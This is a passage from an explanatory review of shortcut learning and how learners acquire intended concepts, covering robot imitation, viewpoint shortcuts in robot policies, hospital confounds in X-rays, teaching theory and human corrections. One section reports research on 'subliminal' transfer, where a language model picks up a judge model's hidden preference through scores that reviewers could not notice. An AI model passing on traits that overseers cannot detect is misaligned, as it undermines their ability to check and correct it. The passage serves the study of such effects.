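A learner can copy past actions even when it has all the information it needs. In the slot machine example, the clone repeated itself because it mistook its own choice for evidence about a hidden fact. Here the learner can see the light, but the last action is easier to read. Repeating that action is wrong only at the rare moments when something changes, but those moments matter most.

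Developers can hide the past action during some of the training so that the network can't depend on it. De Haan and colleagues tried a version of this, and it helped on the two control tasks and in UpNDown, but much less than finding the right set of causes did. Removing all history may also remove information the robot needs, such as the speed of a car, which it can't judge from a single frame.

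### Robots that ignore the instruction

Many robots run on vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In the demonstrations used to train them, a person reads an instruction and steers the robot to carry it out. The camera's position doesn't affect what she decides to do. But if one laboratory films one set of tasks from the left and another films different tasks from the right, the viewpoint predicts the task.

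In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) told three models in simulation to put a spoon on a towel, and all three went to pick up a can of Coke. The models had trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings from many sources. The spoon task came from one source and the Coke task from another. The models apparently relied more on how the scene looked than on the instruction.

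Xing and colleagues trace the problem to how such collections are put together. Suppose two sources share no tasks and no viewpoints, and within each source, task and viewpoint are unrelated. The link between task and viewpoint in the combined data, on a scale from 0 to 1, is then

link = 4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the variety of tasks and viewpoints within the two sources, in bits. With one task and one viewpoint per source, C is 0 and the link is perfect. If each source has four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints, each contributes 2 + 2 bits, so C is 8 and the link falls to a third. It doesn't reach zero, because the viewpoint still reveals which source a recording came from.

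Variety helps only if it breaks the link between the cue and the task. In one simulated experiment, the researchers raised the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint. The robot then failed every time a task appeared from another task's viewpoint.

On a real arm, Xing and colleagues trained a model called π0 with one object and instruction filmed from viewpoint A and another pair filmed from viewpoint B. They then swapped the viewpoints to create a conflict case, where the intended cue and the suspected shortcut lead to different answers. The robot followed the instruction 20% of the time. After they added demonstrations with a third object filmed from both viewpoints, success rose to 75% and the shortcut behaviour disappeared. Computer-generated images of each scene from the other viewpoint raised success to 55%. The third object was unrelated to the two original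 tasks, so a few demonstrations of something else may be enough to teach a robot to ignore the camera's position.

The training data alone don't determine which cue a model learns. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained six models on the same simulated demonstrations of two tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint, and tested them with the viewpoints swapped. They also tried a remedy they call task scrubbing, in which a second network is trained to predict the task from the model's internal summary of the image, and the model is trained to make that prediction harder.

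| Model | Followed the viewpoint | Did the instructed task | Followed the viewpoint after scrubbing | Did the instructed task after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0% | 10% | 0% | 73% |
| SmolVLA without earlier robot training | 17% | 4% | 0% | 64% |
| SmolVLA with an older vision-language network | 45% | 4% | 0% | 64% |
| π0 | 99% | 0% | 0% | 48% |
| MiniVLA | 100% | 0% | 0% | 26% |
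| π0.5 | 100% | 0% | 28% | 28% |

In the first row, SmolVLA never relied on the viewpoint as a shortcut but still usually failed the task. A robot that avoids a known shortcut therefore hasn't necessarily learned the intended concept.

Gerigk and colleagues looked for the reason by blocking different kinds of information inside three of the models. In the early layers, the image pushed the planned movement toward the task paired with the viewpoint. In SmolVLA, later layers used the instruction to correct this, but in models prone to the shortcut the correction was weak or went the wrong way. Scrubbing made the image an unstable guide during training, so the instruction became the easier cue to learn from. The task information remained in the image features, where a simple classifier could still read it.

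In the demonstrations for their real-robot experiments, green cups went on the right and purple cups on the left. When the researchers swapped the colours, SmolVLA still followed the instruction in 77.5% of 40 trials. They then trained it with a blue towel in the background of every purple-cup demonstration, and success in the swapped trials fell to 47.5%. The version with the older vision-language network fell from 57.5% to zero, following the visual cues every time. With scrubbing, the two models succeeded in 92.5% and 100% of the trials with both cues.

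Each real-robot result comes from a single training run, and runs can differ a lot. In the simulation, scrubbing worked on π0.5 in two runs out of three, but in the third the model still followed the viewpoint about 90% of the time. All the tests involved only two tasks, and scrubbing requires the developers to label which task each recording shows.

Other evidence is more ambiguous. In *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) found that π0.5's attention overlapped little with the areas a person had marked as relevant (0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1), even in familiar scenes. On five real tasks, such as assembling a lamp and folding cloth, average success fell from 60% to 27% when the researchers changed something irrelevant, usually by adding unneeded objects. But where a network directs its attention doesn't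 establish what information it uses, and an unfamiliar object on the table could also disrupt a robot that had learned no particular shortcut.

### Hospitals, chest drains and two kinds of label

Two older studies made shortcuts well known in medical imaging. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. About a third of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about one in a hundred from the other. A network could identify almost perfectly where an X-ray came from, partly from the metal markers staff place in the picture to show left and right. Recognising the hospital was therefore an easy way to predict pneumonia, and the pneumonia detector did worse on X-rays from a third hospital system.

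In 2020, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a network used to detect collapsed lungs. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. The network did much better on patients with a drain than on patients without one, although the untreated patients are the ones who need the diagnosis.

A radiologist could explain why neither a metal marker nor a drain is a sign of disease. It is harder to say what a model should do with a cue that she doesn't use but that might be a sign of disease, and the answer depends on where the labels come from.

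If a label records what a radiologist saw, a model that disagrees with her because of a texture she never noticed is marked wrong, even if the patient turns out to have cancer. The same texture can lead the model to an answer that is marked correct if the label comes from a biopsy. The chick study needed independent answers for the same reason.

A cue that the teacher didn't use isn't always a shortcut. A faint texture caused by cancer is a valid cue if the intended concept is "has cancer", but if the concept is "what this radiologist would say", the texture is valid only if it affects what she says.

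An independent test doesn't remove the other shortcuts. A patient with a chest drain has usually had a collapsed lung, no matter who checks, and one hospital may really treat far more pneumonia than another. Biopsies also depend on what experts see, because doctors mostly order them when someone already suspects cancer. A model trained only on those patients learns little about the cancers that nobody suspected.

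### Preferences hidden in a judge's scores

A careful observer could learn to see von Osten's small head movements. When both teacher and learner are language models, the cue can be a statistical pattern that no reader would notice. Researchers found that a model can pick up another model's preference, such as a favourite animal, by training on number sequences that the other model generated. This happened even after they filtered the sequences, and they called it subliminal learning.

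Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a preference can pass through scores alone. A small language model, the student, wrote lists of invented syllables or of numbers such as 4.27. The judge was a copy of the student that the researchers had given a favourite animal, either with an instruction such as "You love elephants" or by further training. It scored the lists by the probability it assigned to them, and training made the student more likely to write lists like those that scored above others in their group of eight. The student never saw any text from the judge, and the rules for the lists excluded the animals' names.

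Each student had a twin that started out identical but trained under a judge with a different favourite. The comparison cancels changes that have nothing to do with the animal, such as learning the format. To a first approximation, one step of training moves the two students' preferences apart by

change ≈ η · Σ d(c) · k(c)

The sum covers all the lists c that the student writes in that step, and η is the step size. The term d(c) is half the difference between the two judges' standardised scores for list c, and k(c) measures how closely making that list more likely is linked to preferring the first animal. The student's preference changes only if the judges disagree about lists linked to that preference in this student.

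The judges did disagree, but in odd ways. In the syllable lists, each judge gave slightly higher scores to strings that shared letters with its animal's name. In the number lists, each judge's animal biased its scores toward larger or smaller numbers, but the bias had nothing to do with the animal's actual size.

Kim and Choi tried 48 combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals. Two were unusable because the student wrote too few valid lists. In 17 of the other 46, they found that the student's preference had moved toward the judge's animal. The shifts were small. In most of the 17, the relative odds of the two animals' names differed by about 7% or less between the twins. When the researchers sampled the students' answers in 12 combinations, they detected a change in only two, which could be chance given the number of comparisons.

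The evidence that the scores carried the preference is stronger. In two combinations, the researchers split each score into a part both judges shared and a part that differed between them. When they removed the part that differed, the students changed as much overall as before but no longer picked up the preference.

They also tried judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers. By the end of training, six of the 12 combinations had reliably shifted how the student described itself, four toward the judge's preference and two away from it. The choices implied by the students' answer probabilities moved by at most one percentage point.

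Kim and Choi didn't test a human judge, but their other results suggest that this route would hardly work with one. They detected no transfer in any of the 46 usable combinations where the judge came from a different family of models. They also found none in 16 tests with larger judges, some of which came from the student's own family. These judges' preferences did show in their scores, but in different lists from the ones that would have moved the student. A person's incidental preferences would presumably match the student's internal workings even less well. People also don't rate a text by calculating its probability, but such fine-grained scores may not be essential. Replacing them with simple rankings made no detectable difference in two combinations.

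People are more likely to meet this problem when they use a copy of the model they are training as the judge. Checking the judge's work would probably not reveal it, because the lists look like nonsense whichever animal the judge prefers, and the preference accounts for only a few per cent of the variation in the scores.

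## When examples are enough to convey the intended concept

Correctly labelled examples can teach a robot the sorter's concept, "soft enough to sell today", if the robot can represent the concept and its observations contain the cue. The examples also have to exclude competing rules, and if several still fit the examples, the robot has to prefer the one the sorter would.

Suppose customers like Kent mangoes softer than Mahachanok mangoes, so the sorter uses a different firmness cut-off for each. A robot has a pressure sensor and can recognise both varieties, but its program allows only one cut-off, so it can't represent the sorter's rule. Wherever training puts the cut-off, the robot will misjudge some fruit of one variety or the other.

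A robot with only a camera lacks the cue, so even a network that could represent any rule about its pictures wouldn't help.

Suppose the robot now has both the sensor and the flexible network, but every soft mango in its training crates is yellow and every hard one is green. These examples don't rule out colour as the intended concept. A new colleague would probably still learn softness from them, but a network tends to learn whichever cue is easier to extract, so the same crates might be enough to teach the colleague but not the robot.

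The robot doesn't need to share the sorter's preferences if the examples rule out every rival, and if it does share them, a few ambiguous examples are enough. But neither better examples nor shared preferences can make up for a missing sensor or a rule the robot can't represent.

### The fewest examples that will do

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, ask how many examples a helpful teacher needs. They start from a class C, which contains every concept the learner might consider. A teaching sequence for a concept is a set of labelled examples that fits that concept and no other in the class. The teaching dimension is the length of the shortest teaching sequence for the concept that is hardest to teach:

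TD(C) = max over c in C of (length of the shortest teaching sequence for c)

The examples have to work for any learner that drops a rule as soon as an example contradicts it. This requirement stops the teacher and learner from using a private code, such as showing mango number 12 to mean rule number 12.

If the robot knows that the rule is a single cut-off on a firmness scale, a teacher can convey it with two examples, the hardest mango that is still ready and the softest that isn't. *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) compares this with other ways of learning a cut-off. With n random examples, the error shrinks roughly as 1/n. A learner that picks its own questions can halve the error with each one.

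Irrelevant features needn't increase the number of examples a teacher has to show. Suppose a mango is ready when it is soft and unbruised, and the robot records 20 yes-or-no features of each mango. For rules that require a combination of features, *Mixed Initiative Active Learning* gives the teaching dimension, the number of examples needed, as min(r + 2, n + 1), where r is the number of relevant features and n the total. Here r is 2 and n is 20, so the teacher needs four examples. The teacher shows two ready mangoes that differ in all 18 irrelevant features, then one that differs from a ready mango only in being hard, and one that differs only in being bruised.

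Other simple-looking concepts take many examples to teach. Suppose a learner looking at a crate of 100 numbered mangoes considers 101 possibilities: either all of them are ready, or all but one are. To teach "all but number 17", the teacher only needs to show number 17. To teach "all are ready", she has to show all 100, because each ready mango rules out only one alternative. If the learner had never considered "all are ready", the teaching dimension would fall from 100 to 1.

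The number of examples therefore depends on which rivals the learner considers, and a teacher who perceives different things may not know what those rivals are. The sorter can't deliberately rule out a mark on the tray that only an infrared camera picks up. Even with a full list of rivals, it is hard to find the shortest sequence of examples that eliminates them all. Goldman and Kearns show that this is equivalent to the set cover problem, with each example "covering" the rivals it eliminates. No known method solves large cases both quickly and exactly.

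If the learner's class of rules doesn't contain the concept, no number of examples is enough. Examples can only remove rules from the class, so the learner ends up with a wrong rule or with none. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) sets the teaching dimension of a rule to infinity when no teaching set exists for it.

Finding that no rule fits the examples would at least be informative. *Classifying the Arithmetical Complexity of Teaching Models* (2016) describes a variant called the extended teaching dimension, which also covers concepts outside the class. It counts the examples needed to eliminate all but at most one rule, and one more well-chosen example could then show that no rule fits. But most trained networks don't stop and report this. They use the rule with the fewest errors, as the camera-only clone did when it got 30 out of 100 mangoes wrong.

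The remedy is to give the robot another sensor or a richer set of rules. *Analysis of a Design Pattern for Teaching with Features and Labels* (2016) criticises the theory of teaching dimension for leaving features out. A developer can't use the theory to decide when to stop labelling mangoes and add a pressure sensor.

### When the cues conflict in one mango out of a hundred

Suppose the robot can feel firmness and see colour, and the two cues disagree on 1% of mangoes. The chance that 100 random mangoes include none of these is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. It takes 299 mangoes to bring that chance down to about 5%.

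The sorter also makes mistakes. If she mislabels 2% of the fruit at random, a robot that goes by firmness agrees with 98.0% of her labels. A robot that goes by colour agrees when the cues match and she is right, and also when they conflict and she is wrong:

0.99 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.9704

The colour robot scores less than one percentage point below the firmness robot. If the developers tested the two robots on separate batches of 1,000 mangoes, the colour robot would get the higher score about 7% of the time. In the conflict cases, the firmness robot would agree with her 98% of the time and the colour robot 2%.

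This calculation assumes that her mistakes are unrelated to colour. If she is in a hurry and lets yellow peel influence her, her mistakes will be concentrated where the cues conflict. In the worst case, she mislabels every conflict case, which accounts for half of her mistakes. The colour robot would then agree with 99% of her labels, and the firmness robot still with only 98%. More labels of this kind would make the evidence for the wrong rule seem stronger.

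### Choosing a contrasting pair

A developer would need about 1,000 randomly chosen mangoes to get ten conflict cases, but a teacher who knows what she is looking for can pick out ten deliberately.

She can do better still by choosing examples in pairs. If two mangoes match in everything but firmness and get different labels, every rule that ignores firmness is wrong, including rules nobody has thought of. Two ready mangoes that are equally soft but differ in colour, size and smell are evidence against all three of those cues. Randomly chosen examples rarely form such pairs.

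A single pair may not have much effect on a real network, however. Goldman and Kearns's learner drops a rule after one contradiction, but two mangoes out of 10,000 barely change the average error that a network minimises. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* raises the related objection that the classic theory doesn't describe modern learners, which select one rule by weighing errors against a penalty. The developer may have to collect many pairs or give them extra weight in training.

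The sorter also has to know what to vary and what to hold constant. If she responds to the smell at the stem without realising it, she will pick pairs that differ in softness and usually in smell too, so the robot can't tell which matters. The radiologists who sensed an abnormality at a glance would have struggled even more to find two mammograms that differed only in a texture they couldn't describe.

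But she can still judge pairs that somebody else puts together. A developer can look for mangoes that give almost identical readings on the robot's sensors and ask her to sort them, which she can do without having a word for the cue she uses. If she consistently puts such mangoes in different bins, the robot lacks that cue or gives it too little weight.

### People who teach on purpose

Most demonstrations for robots record somebody doing a job. People behave differently when they mean to teach, and Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, model how:

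P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

Here h is the concept, d is a set of examples, and α is how strongly the teacher favours the most helpful set. When α = 0, she picks at random among examples that fit the concept. The learner takes into account that she chose the examples to help.

In one experiment, a teacher saw a rectangle on a board and marked points as inside or outside it so that a learner could work out where it was. All points inside the rectangle are equally correct, but some are much more useful. Adjusted for area, 87% of the 18 teachers' inside points were in the corners, and 97% of their outside points were in the band closest to the edge. Learners who believed a teacher had chosen the points drew rectangles with the inside points near the corners, while learners who had picked the points themselves did not.

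In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) extended the idea from single examples to whole demonstrations. They told 58 people which colours of tile on a grid were safe and which would lose them points, and asked them to reach a goal. Half simply played, while the others knew that someone would watch them and then apply what they learned to a different grid. The players took efficient routes. Those who were teaching took detours that lost them no points, wandering over several safe colours and revisiting tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the players.

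The researchers then gave both sets of routes to a standard algorithm for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone values from their actions. Its estimates were closer to the true values with the teaching routes, even though it did not take into account that anyone was teaching. The teaching routes also helped human observers. In *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020), the odds of judging a colour correctly were about 1.5 times as high after a teaching route. Telling observers that the route was meant to communicate raised the odds by a factor of only 1.14, so the choice of route mattered more than knowing its purpose.

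A mango sorter who wanted to teach would probably linger over a hard yellow mango, press it twice and put it in the "not ready" bin. A developer could learn more by asking her for demonstrations like this than by recording an ordinary shift. But the people in these experiments knew exactly which colours were safe and that the observer could see colours. A teacher with an unreported cue doesn't know exactly what the cue is or whether the system can perceive it.

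Trusting a teacher's choices also has a drawback. Ouyang and Frank (2017), in *Pedagogical learning*, note that examples work best when learners know that somebody chose them for teaching. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) found that teaching speeds up children's learning but narrows the range of hypotheses they consider. If a robot assumed that the sorter had shown it everything relevant, it might take her silence about smell as evidence that smell doesn't matter.

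Human teachers don't follow the model exactly either. In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, people chose simpler examples than the model predicted, and adding a complexity penalty to the model didn't fully explain the difference.

### Teachers who can't see the cue

Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, deliberately had teachers and learners perceive different things. A learner had eight seconds per round to steer a character around a screen and collect objects worth between −10 and 10 points. The learner saw the objects' shapes and colours, which determined the points, but not the points themselves. The teacher saw the points, and half of the teachers also saw the shapes and colours. After each round, the teacher either played the same round while the learner watched or sent written messages.

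| Average final score of the learner | Teacher saw shapes and colours | Teacher saw only points |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |
| Written messages | 100 | 59 |

Players without a teacher also averaged 59. Teachers who couldn't see the shapes wrote things like "top left corner is the best", which was little help in the next round. But when they played, they went for the valuable objects, and the learner could see that these were circles.

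This is encouraging for teachers who can't name their cues, because they can convey a distinction without describing it in the learner's terms, as long as their choices are right and the learner can see what those choices depend on. The layout also changed every round, so the learner couldn't use position as a shortcut. A packing house would have to arrange similar variety in its layouts.

The examples conveyed the concept only roughly, though, because a teacher who collects a pink circle may want it for its color, its shape, or the combination. Pink circles were worth the most, and only learners whose teachers could see the shapes and write about them weighted that combination correctly.

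Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Show or tell?*, repeated the comparison with rules of different complexity. Demonstrations worked for simple rules, but learners tended to oversimplify complex ones. Written messages conveyed complex rules better, provided the teacher could see the features. Three quarters of the demonstrations just earned the highest possible score, so most teachers weren't constructing contrasts. Those who saw only points couldn't have contrasted the features, because they didn't see them. The researchers in the earlier study suggest starting with demonstrations and correcting the details in words.

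### Learners who group things differently

Examples can't cover every situation, so the learner has to decide which new cases are like the old ones. Ludwig Wittgenstein, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), imagines someone who defines "two" by pointing at two nuts. The listener may take "two" as the name of those particular nuts. He also imagines a pupil who learns to count up in twos, reaches 1,000 and continues with 1,004 and 1,008, believing he is going on in the same way. More examples wouldn't necessarily help, because the pupil may misread those too. Wittgenstein compares him to a person who responds to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip back to the wrist.

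The philosopher W. V. Quine gives a similar argument in "Natural Kinds" (1969). A child who learns "yellow" from samples has to guess how far the word extends, and the things she wrongly calls yellow become samples of what isn't yellow. But this works only if some things already seem more alike to her than others. Otherwise a new object would seem equally similar to every sample, and no sample could teach her anything. Quine thinks that people are born with such a sense of similarity and that natural selection shaped it, which would explain why it often works. He also points out that it gives colour far more importance than physics does.

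The robot's sense of similarity comes from its sensors, its design and its earlier training. The argument shows that the robot needs such a sense, and that it has to match the sorter's wherever her examples leave the answer open, but doesn't show that it has to match everywhere. Quine's child can correct her own guesses, and a robot that groups mangoes by colour can learn the sorter's concept from enough soft green ones, as long as it can represent firmness.

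How much similarity is needed? Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, measure it with questions of the form "is a closer to b than to c?" If teacher and learner disagree on a share ε of these questions, then in their model the amount of information the teacher has to send grows in proportion to

1 / (1 − H(ε)), where H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

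With 10% disagreement, the teacher has to send about 1.9 times as much as with none, and with 30%, about 8.4 times as much. At 50%, the learner can learn nothing from her answers. Above 50%, the amount she has to send falls again, because a learner that knows most answers are wrong can reverse them.

"Alignment with Human Representations Supports Robust Few-Shot Learning" compared 491 image models with similarity judgments from 1,200 people. As its formula predicted, the models that agreed with people most and those that agreed least learned new categories from a few examples better than the models in between. Agreement with people therefore seems to help but not to be essential. However, the formula treats disagreements as random, and a robot that groups fruit by colour will misread the same kind of example every time.

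In *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024) directly varied how similar the learner's grid of items was to the teacher's. Both grids held the same items. Items of the same category were near each other on the teacher's grid, but some items had changed places on the learner's. The teacher, a program, revealed one labelled item from each category, and the learner had to label the rest.

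In experiments with 480 human learners, a teacher that made no errors but had a similarity to the learner of only 0.3 did about as well as one that mislabelled 40% of items but had a similarity of 0.8. This suggests that a more accurate teacher isn't always a better one. The exact trade-off probably doesn't carry over to other tasks, because the researchers varied the error rates after the experiment, the learners had a single lesson, and swapping positions on a grid is a crude model of perceiving the world differently. When the categories ran in columns, many learners used their own strategies, and the benefit of greater similarity was less clear.

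### Does a safe system need its overseer's concepts?

AI safety researchers have disagreed about how much these differences matter. Some think an AI system must learn human representations to generalise as people do, and that it must generalise as people do to be safe in open-ended work. Much of what people know is perceptual and hard to put into words. Someone can tell an awkward friend to stop reading prepared replies from slips of paper on a date, but it is much harder to explain what is wrong with doing that in a way that helps him avoid similar mistakes. A well-meaning system with alien concepts might not distinguish catastrophic mistakes from minor ones. These researchers accept that narrow tasks such as playing Go don't require shared concepts.

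Their opponents agree that AI systems will probably generalise differently from people, but they don't want safety to depend on predicting how. They would aim for good performance in the situations the system trains on, and separately try to guarantee that people keep control of it in new ones. That guarantee requires the system to avoid doing active harm, which is easier than getting every new case right. They also expect innocent mistakes with catastrophic results to be rare, and worry more about systems that aren't trying to do what people want. A later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, concedes that less human-like motivations make it harder to ensure safe behaviour in new situations.

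The second view is more persuasive where the system can stop and ask. A sorting robot with the wrong concept of ripeness could do little harm if it set unfamiliar mangoes aside for the sorter, but it would have to notice that they were unfamiliar. To a robot trained on Mahachanok mangoes, a ripe Kent may look like a green mango, and the robot would put it in the "not ready" bin without asking anyone.

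## Corrections, marked features and gaze as further teaching signals

A robot that misjudges Kent mangoes and doesn't ask for help can still improve if the human sorter watches it work and corrects it. She can also point out what matters in a scene, and an eye tracker can record where she looks while she sorts the fruit herself. Some of these signals depend on her knowing which cue she uses.

### Labelling the situations the learner gets into

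The standard way to organise corrections is DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published in 2011. It works in rounds:

1. The learner trains on the teacher's demonstrations, as in behavioural cloning.
2. The learner does the task itself, and the system records every situation it gets into.
3. The teacher says what she would have done in each of those situations.
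4. The learner trains again on the demonstrations and all her answers so far, then goes back to step 2.

The car that stays put after a red light turns green has learned to repeat its last action, which fits 299 of 300 recorded choices. If it stands there for 30 seconds, the teacher labels 300 moments "go", and the car's last action before each was to stay. Repeating the last action now fits only 299 of 600 examples, so the next round of training favours a better rule, such as one based on the colour of the traffic light. The dashboard light stops working as a shortcut for a similar reason. When the car approaches a pedestrian without braking, the dashboard light is off but the teacher's answer is "brake".

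DAgger exposes these shortcuts because the car's own mistakes lead it into situations where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. A sorting robot's mistakes don't change which mango comes next on the belt, so soft fruit is still mostly yellow, and the sorter's answers are just more labels on randomly chosen mangoes.

Labelling every moment is also tedious. In HG-DAgger, a 2019 variant, a person watches the robot and takes control only when something goes wrong. Many later methods also learn from such takeovers (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026, *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*).

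### How many corrections a shortcut provokes

The expected number of useful corrections is

corrections = n × e × v

where n is the number of actions, e is the share of them that the shortcut gets wrong, and v is the share of those failures that the teacher perceives and corrects. If the wrong cue gives the right action 99% of the time and she catches every failure, 1,000 actions yield about ten corrections. She makes mistakes too. If she wrongly overrules 2% of the robot's good decisions, the same 1,000 actions also yield about 20 mistaken corrections.

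The value of v can be much lower than we would expect from the teacher's skill. The sorter judges by feel, but people usually supervise a robot by watching it, often through a camera. She sees a yellow mango go into the "ready" bin and has no reason to object, even if the mango is hard. To catch all ten failures, she would have to press all 1,000 mangoes, which is the job she wanted the robot to do. If the failure is a bruise hidden under an apple's peel, v is zero even when she handles every apple.

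A missed failure can also do harm. In Guo and colleagues' system, the robot keeps learning while the operator supervises. When she doesn't intervene, the system treats the action as acceptable and trains the robot to repeat it, even if it was a mistake she couldn't perceive.

Even a good correction shows the robot that its action was wrong but not which cue misled it. The hard yellow mango that the sorter moves may also be smaller than the others and have a darker stem. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes the same problem when people correct a robot by pushing its arm, since one push changes many features. Someone who pushes the arm down to keep a cup near the table may also move the cup closer to a laptop, and the robot could conclude that she wants the cup near the laptop. Andrea Bajcsy and colleagues found that robots learned fewer unintended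 lessons if each push updated only the feature it changed most.

De Haan and colleagues' method learns more from each answer by asking the teacher about situations where the candidate causes predict different actions. But both remedies assume the robot already considers the right feature.

### Noticing that a feature is missing

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, give a robot a way to notice when the right feature isn't there. The robot starts with a list of features a person might care about, such as a cup's distance from the table. It considers many sets of weights θ on those features, and each set gives every possible motion x a cost C_θ(x). The robot assumes that a person tends to choose motions with a low cost:

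P(x | θ, β) = exp(−β · C_θ(x)) / Σ exp(−β · C_θ(x′))

The sum runs over the motions x′ she could have chosen. The number β measures how closely her choices follow the cost. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at a very high β she almost always picks the cheapest motion. Earlier methods usually fixed β in advance. Here, the robot estimates it together with the weights, updating its belief b after each demonstration or correction:

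b_new(θ, β) ∝ P(x | θ, β) · b(θ, β)

Suppose the person had only two possible motions, and under some θ the one she chose has a cost 2 higher than the other's. The probability of her choice is 50% if β is 0, 12% if β is 1 and 0.2% if β is 3, so the lowest β explains her choice best. If its cost is 2 lower instead, the probabilities are 50%, 88% and 99.8%, and the highest β explains it best. If her choice looks poor under every θ, the robot infers a low β for each and can conclude that none of its features explains her choice. It raises a flag if the most probable β is below some threshold for every θ.

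In one example, the robot's three features were the efficiency of its motion, the cup's distance from the table and the cup's distance from a laptop. After a computer-generated demonstration of keeping the cup close to the table, the robot settled on the right weights with the highest β. A real person's less exact demonstration of the same thing gave the right weights with a somewhat lower β. The third demonstration kept the cup away from a person's body, which wasn't one of the three features, and the robot's belief spread over all the weights, at the lowest values of β. When a person pushes the robot in the middle of a task, the researchers use a faster approximation.

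A robot that flags a correction it can't explain can stop and ask. Bobu and colleagues also suggest that in some settings it could discard the correction instead. This would be a bad policy with a sorter who uses an unreported cue, because the robot would discard the corrections that depend on that cue.

The researchers acknowledge that the method can also miss a gap when the robot's features happen to explain the person's input fairly well. A sorting robot with a feature for colour but none for firmness would explain most of the sorter's choices by colour, and might attribute the exceptions to carelessness. Such accidental explanations become more likely as the robot's list of features grows, and exposing them would take much more input from the sorter.

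### Teaching the missing feature

Once the robot knows that something is missing, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, have it ask for feature traces rather than more demonstrations of the whole task. In a feature trace, a person guides the robot from a situation where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach the robot not to carry coffee over a laptop, she places the robot's hand above the laptop and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance, then repeats this in other directions.

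A neural network φ learns to give each situation s a value between 0 and 1. For any two situations on a trace, training raises the probability that the earlier one has more of the feature:

P(s has more than s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

Training also moves the starting points of all traces towards one shared value, and does the same for the end points. A trace in the experiments had 39 situations on average, which makes 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 pairs, so ten traces provide more than 7,000 comparisons. The robot then adds the new feature to its list and uses the push it couldn't explain earlier to work out how much weight to give the feature.

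Using traces from someone who knew the method, a real robot arm learned features such as keeping a cup upright. In three tasks, it estimated what the person wanted more accurately than a robot that learned everything from demonstrations, however much data the two had. But the shortcut problem reappeared on a smaller scale. Accidental correlations in the data made the network perform poorly when its input included both positions and orientations, so the researchers gave it only one kind at a time.

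They also had 12 people teach a simulated arm by dragging it with a cursor. Each person gave ten traces for each of three features: distance from a table, from a laptop and from a person. The learned features were much closer in accuracy to those taught by experts than to random ones. The remaining difference wasn't statistically reliable, but a study this small could easily miss a real difference. Robots that used these people's features also estimated the intended goal better than robots that learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm.

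All the participants had a technical background, and 11 of the 12 were men. The researchers also told them which feature to teach, which is a more important limitation for unreported cues. Bobu and colleagues say they still need to test whether people can teach features they know only implicitly.

In principle, a teacher can give a trace without naming the feature, just by putting examples in order. The sorter could line up mangoes from least to most ready and let the robot press each one. As with contrasting pairs, somebody else may have to choose the mangoes, so that the softer ones aren't also yellower.

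Later work makes the method more flexible. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) has people teach every feature separately before demonstrating how to trade them off. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, a person can make a trace by moving objects instead of the robot. This works better for a feature like a mango's ripeness, because moving the robot's arm doesn't change it.

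The robot can also prompt the teacher, as in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), where it names the feature it is unsure about and then asks for demonstrations. This could help a teacher who wouldn't have thought to mention a cue, since people recognise their own policy more easily than they describe it. But the robot can only name features it already has.

### When the learner can copy its own input

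Corrections can create a shortcut of their own, depending on how developers turn them into training data. Guo and colleagues leave a large robot model unchanged and train a small network to adjust its movements. When the operator takes over, the system compares her action a_h with the action a_b that the large model was about to take. The small network has to predict the difference:

target = a_h − a_b

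Suppose the large model is about to move a plug 5 mm to the right, and the operator moves it 7 mm. The small network's target is the 2 mm difference, and it should learn what in the scene calls for the extra movement. If the network is also given the large model's planned movement, it can instead reach the target by working out the operator's full 7 mm from the images and subtracting the planned 5 mm.

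The proof takes one line. If Δ is the small network's output, its error is

Δ − (a_h − a_b) = (a_b + Δ) − a_h

The left side is the error in predicting the correction, and the right side is the error in imitating the operator from scratch. The two training problems are therefore the same when a_b is among the inputs, however much data there is. Copying a_b with its sign reversed gives the network one part of the target, but it must still learn the operator's entire skill to produce the other part. This wouldn't matter with unlimited data and a powerful network, but a small network trained on a few takeovers has little chance of learning that skill, especially as takeovers happen where the much larger model has already failed.

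Guo and colleagues solve this by telling the small network only how large the planned movement is. They compared several versions in a simulation where the robot has to stick a soft pad onto a target:

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Large model alone | 57.5% |
| With a small network that receives the planned action | 40% |
| With a small network that doesn't | 95% |
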